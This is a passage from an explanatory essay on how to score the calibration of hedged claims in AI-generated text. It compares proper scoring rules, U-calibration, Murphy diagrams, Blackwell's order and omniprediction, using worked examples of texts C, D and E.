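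The choice of weights also affects the ranking of real forecasters. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events. Their rankings under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15. One person, who made extreme forecasts that were sometimes wrong, came third under the Brier score and last under the log score. Ten people is a small sample, but the choice of rule also changed the result of a larger comparison. The crowd's average forecast beat 519 of 624 individuals under the Brier score, but only 333, barely more than half, under a strictly proper rule that emphasised low thresholds.

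Any distribution of thresholds without gaps produces a strictly proper score, so requiring strict propriety doesn't determine which distribution to use. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training reward from such a distribution, which the developer still has to choose.

A compromise is to average only over plausible thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique* shows that this takes little extra work. The evaluator moves every belief outside the range to the nearest end of it, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment. The difference, suitably scaled, is the average loss over those thresholds. Text D's average loss is 0.025 lower than text C's for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.025 higher for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

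The paper applies the method to breast-cancer prevention, where experts disagree about whether the risk threshold for offering tamoxifen should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the four prediction models was trained with the 2% threshold in mind. It had the worst Brier loss over all thresholds, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three, but between 1.66% and 3% its loss was about 18% lower than theirs. Doctors choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that best suited the decision. Few uses of AI text have such well-studied thresholds, so an evaluator would often have to guess the range.

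### Protecting the worst-off reader

An evaluator can ask how badly any reader could fare, instead of averaging. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example in which the forecaster with the better average score leaves a bettor worse off. An event happens half the time. One forecaster always announces 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, which gives a Brier loss of 0.20. Another always says 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25. A bettor who bets that the event will happen wins 0.9 if it does and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against the event wins 0.1 if correct and loses 0.9 if wrong. A bettor who believes the 50% forecast always bets that the event will happen and wins 0.4 on average, but one who trusts the first forecaster averages only 0.3.

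Other scores have the same problem. For every bounded proper score, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a forecaster who does as well as the constant forecast under that score but worse under some other proper score. They therefore define the U-calibration error as the most that any reader with bounded payoffs could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of always believing the overall frequency. This definition covers infinitely many decisions, but for yes-or-no events, checking only those with a single threshold gives at least half the true maximum.

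Perfectly calibrated forecasts have no U-calibration error, but uncalibrated forecasts can have none either. Suppose a forecaster starts from 50% and moves each forecast very slightly towards what happens, by a different amount each time. Every number then occurs only once, so the calibration error is large. But no reader does worse by using these forecasts than by believing 50% throughout, because every change was in the right direction. U-calibration is also easier to achieve, since a forecaster making one prediction a day for *T* days can keep the expected average U-calibration error to the order of 1/√*T*, which is impossible for ECE.

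Calibration decision loss also covers every bounded decision, but uses a stricter comparison. The readers who gave graded hedges too little weight believed strong claims at 0.99 and weak ones at 0.75. At a threshold just below 0.75, using the threshold losses from the Brier score, they lose 0.05 more per claim than if they had believed every claim at 0.70, and 0.125 more than readers who knew what each hedge meant. U-calibration uses the first comparison, and calibration decision loss uses the second.

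Neither measure can choose between texts C and D, since both texts have an error of zero, as does uniform hedging.

Guo and colleagues suggest a worst-case version of the value of information, which takes the lowest value over all thresholds. Over the full range from 0 to 1 this is always zero, because a reader with a threshold of 0 or 1 has nothing to gain from any text. The evaluator no longer has to choose weights for the thresholds but must choose a narrower range, and small changes in its end points can reverse the verdict. For thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7, text D's lowest value is 0.111 and text C's is 0.067. For thresholds from 0.55 to 0.72, text D's lowest value is 0.071 and text C's is 0.148.

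### Curves, and texts that win everywhere

An evaluator can report the payoff at each threshold instead of combining the thresholds. The table does this for texts C and D, and for a text E, whose three hedges leave readers with beliefs of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30.

| Action threshold | Text C | Text D | Text E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
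| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls plots of this kind Murphy diagrams, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. One probability forecast dominates another if its expected loss is no higher at any threshold between 0 and 1. Text E dominates both C and D, so an evaluator can prefer it without knowing the readers' payoffs. To choose between C and D, a reader has to compare their curves at the reader's own threshold.

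When the curves for two texts cross, they don't show which text is better overall. This is inconvenient for a leaderboard and makes the curves useless as a training reward. Curves also need more data than an average does, because two texts differ at a given threshold only when they leave readers with beliefs on opposite sides of it. In a small study, two curves may cross by chance. The curves still depend on the questions, the weights and the readers, so a text that does better at every threshold on a quiz could do worse in another setting.

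Blackwell's order compares the information in texts, not readers' actual beliefs. Text E ranks above C because anyone could turn E into C by giving the middling and worst claims the same hedge, and it ranks above D for a similar reason. C and D are unranked because neither can be turned into the other. Guo and colleagues note that for yes-or-no claims, an evaluator can test the order by comparing ideal agents at every threshold, without considering more complicated decisions.

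A text can rank higher in Blackwell's order and still lead some readers to worse decisions. Graded hedges contain more information than a uniform "probably", but at a threshold of 0.72, readers who underweight the graded hedges act on every claim and lose 0.071 on average, while readers of the uniform text act on none and lose nothing. Blackwell's order is therefore sound for ranking the information that texts make available, but it is a poor predictor of how actual readers will fare.

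### One forecast for every decision

Text E also does exactly as well as the better of C and D at every threshold in the table. Researchers studying omniprediction look for forecasts like this. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes training one predictor before anyone has chosen a loss function. Each decision-maker later converts the predictor's probabilities into actions with a simple rule suited to their own losses. For every loss in a given family, these actions are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in a fixed comparison group, even if that rule was designed for that loss alone.

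Ordinary calibration isn't enough to make one predictor work for many loss functions, but Gopalan and Hu explain that multicalibration is sufficient if its subgroups are rich enough. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) contrasts this single-predictor approach with the conventional view that every loss function needs its own trained model.

For AI text, this is an argument for stating distinct probabilities and letting readers apply their own thresholds. But the guarantee applies only relative to the texts being compared. Text E matches the better of C and D, but a text by a better-informed AI could beat all three. The theory also assumes that readers receive the probabilities exactly. If they can remember only two levels of confidence, the writer has to merge the middling claims with either the best or the worst, which means choosing between texts C and D again.

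### Readers who don't choose the best action

The methods above mostly assume that readers take the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose instead that a cautious reader's payoffs imply a probability threshold of 0.5 for acting, but the reader acts only above 0.8. This reader gets an average payoff of 0.267 with text C and 0 with text D. An evaluator who used the threshold implied by the payoffs would recommend D.

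This reader can do better with inaccurate beliefs than with accurate ones. If text D exaggerated the 0.75 to 0.85, the reader would act on two-thirds of the claims and average 0.333. A proper score would penalise the exaggeration, because it assumes that readers act on their beliefs in the best way.

Language models can also make poor decisions in the opposite direction. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models were told about increasingly large penalties for wrong answers. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they kept answering when they should have abstained. On hard questions, their average payoff fell far below zero, the payoff for declining every question. A score calculated from their stated confidence alone would not have reflected these poor decisions.

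Attitudes to risk can also distort the beliefs readers report. A reader paid by a proper score has a reason to be truthful if each extra dollar is worth the same to them, but may misreport their beliefs if avoiding a bad result matters more to them than getting a very good one. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* finds that in many situations, risk attitudes affect reports least under the logarithmic score. That is a reason to pay readers by the log score, though the evaluator can still use another score to compare the texts.

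### Readers who only want to know

Many people who read an AI's account of a racing-car designer's life are not using it to make a decision. Asking for their action threshold would be artificial, but they still have reason to prefer accurate beliefs.

One natural measure for these readers is how much information they gain. Before reading, they give every claim a probability of 0.60. Text C reduces their uncertainty by 0.153 bits per claim and text D by 0.136, so they appear to learn more from text C. These figures are differences in log loss, converted to bits, so using them means accepting the heavy weight that the log score puts on extreme thresholds.

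Curious readers don't care equally about every claim, either. Someone interested in engineering may want to know which cars the designer worked on but not mind being wrong about the designer's birthplace. Counting bits treats both facts alike. Readers who are only curious today may also use what they learned in a decision next year, which is a reason to give them distinct probabilities, as text E does.

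### Does scoring beliefs avoid the choice?

An evaluator who uses a single score for beliefs is still implicitly choosing how much each decision counts. Every proper score for a yes-or-no claim is a weighted mixture of threshold decisions, and the comparison of texts C and D shows that the weights can determine which text scores better. For a curious reader, an evaluator may choose the log score because it measures information, without having any decision in mind, but it will still rank texts exactly as if readers faced its particular mixture of decisions.

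In Merkle and Steyvers' data, rankings changed little between scoring rules that weighted the two kinds of mistake in the same ratio, as long as the ratio wasn't extreme. An evaluator choosing a rule should therefore put more effort into working out whether readers lose more by believing false claims or by doubting true ones than into the exact formula. Zhao and colleagues imagine forecasters advertising the family of losses their guarantee covers, so that decision-makers can check whether it includes their own loss. Evaluators could likewise state the thresholds behind a score.

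Collecting beliefs has an advantage over collecting decisions, because a single reported belief can be applied to many thresholds. If a reader declines to act at a threshold of 0.8, the evaluator learns only that their belief was probably below 0.8, and can't tell whether they would have acted at 0.5. If the reader reports a belief of 0.75, the evaluator can infer that they would decline at 0.8 and act at 0.5, assuming they act on that belief. An evaluator who publishes each reader's probabilities along with the outcomes lets other people rescore the same texts for decisions nobody had considered when the study began.
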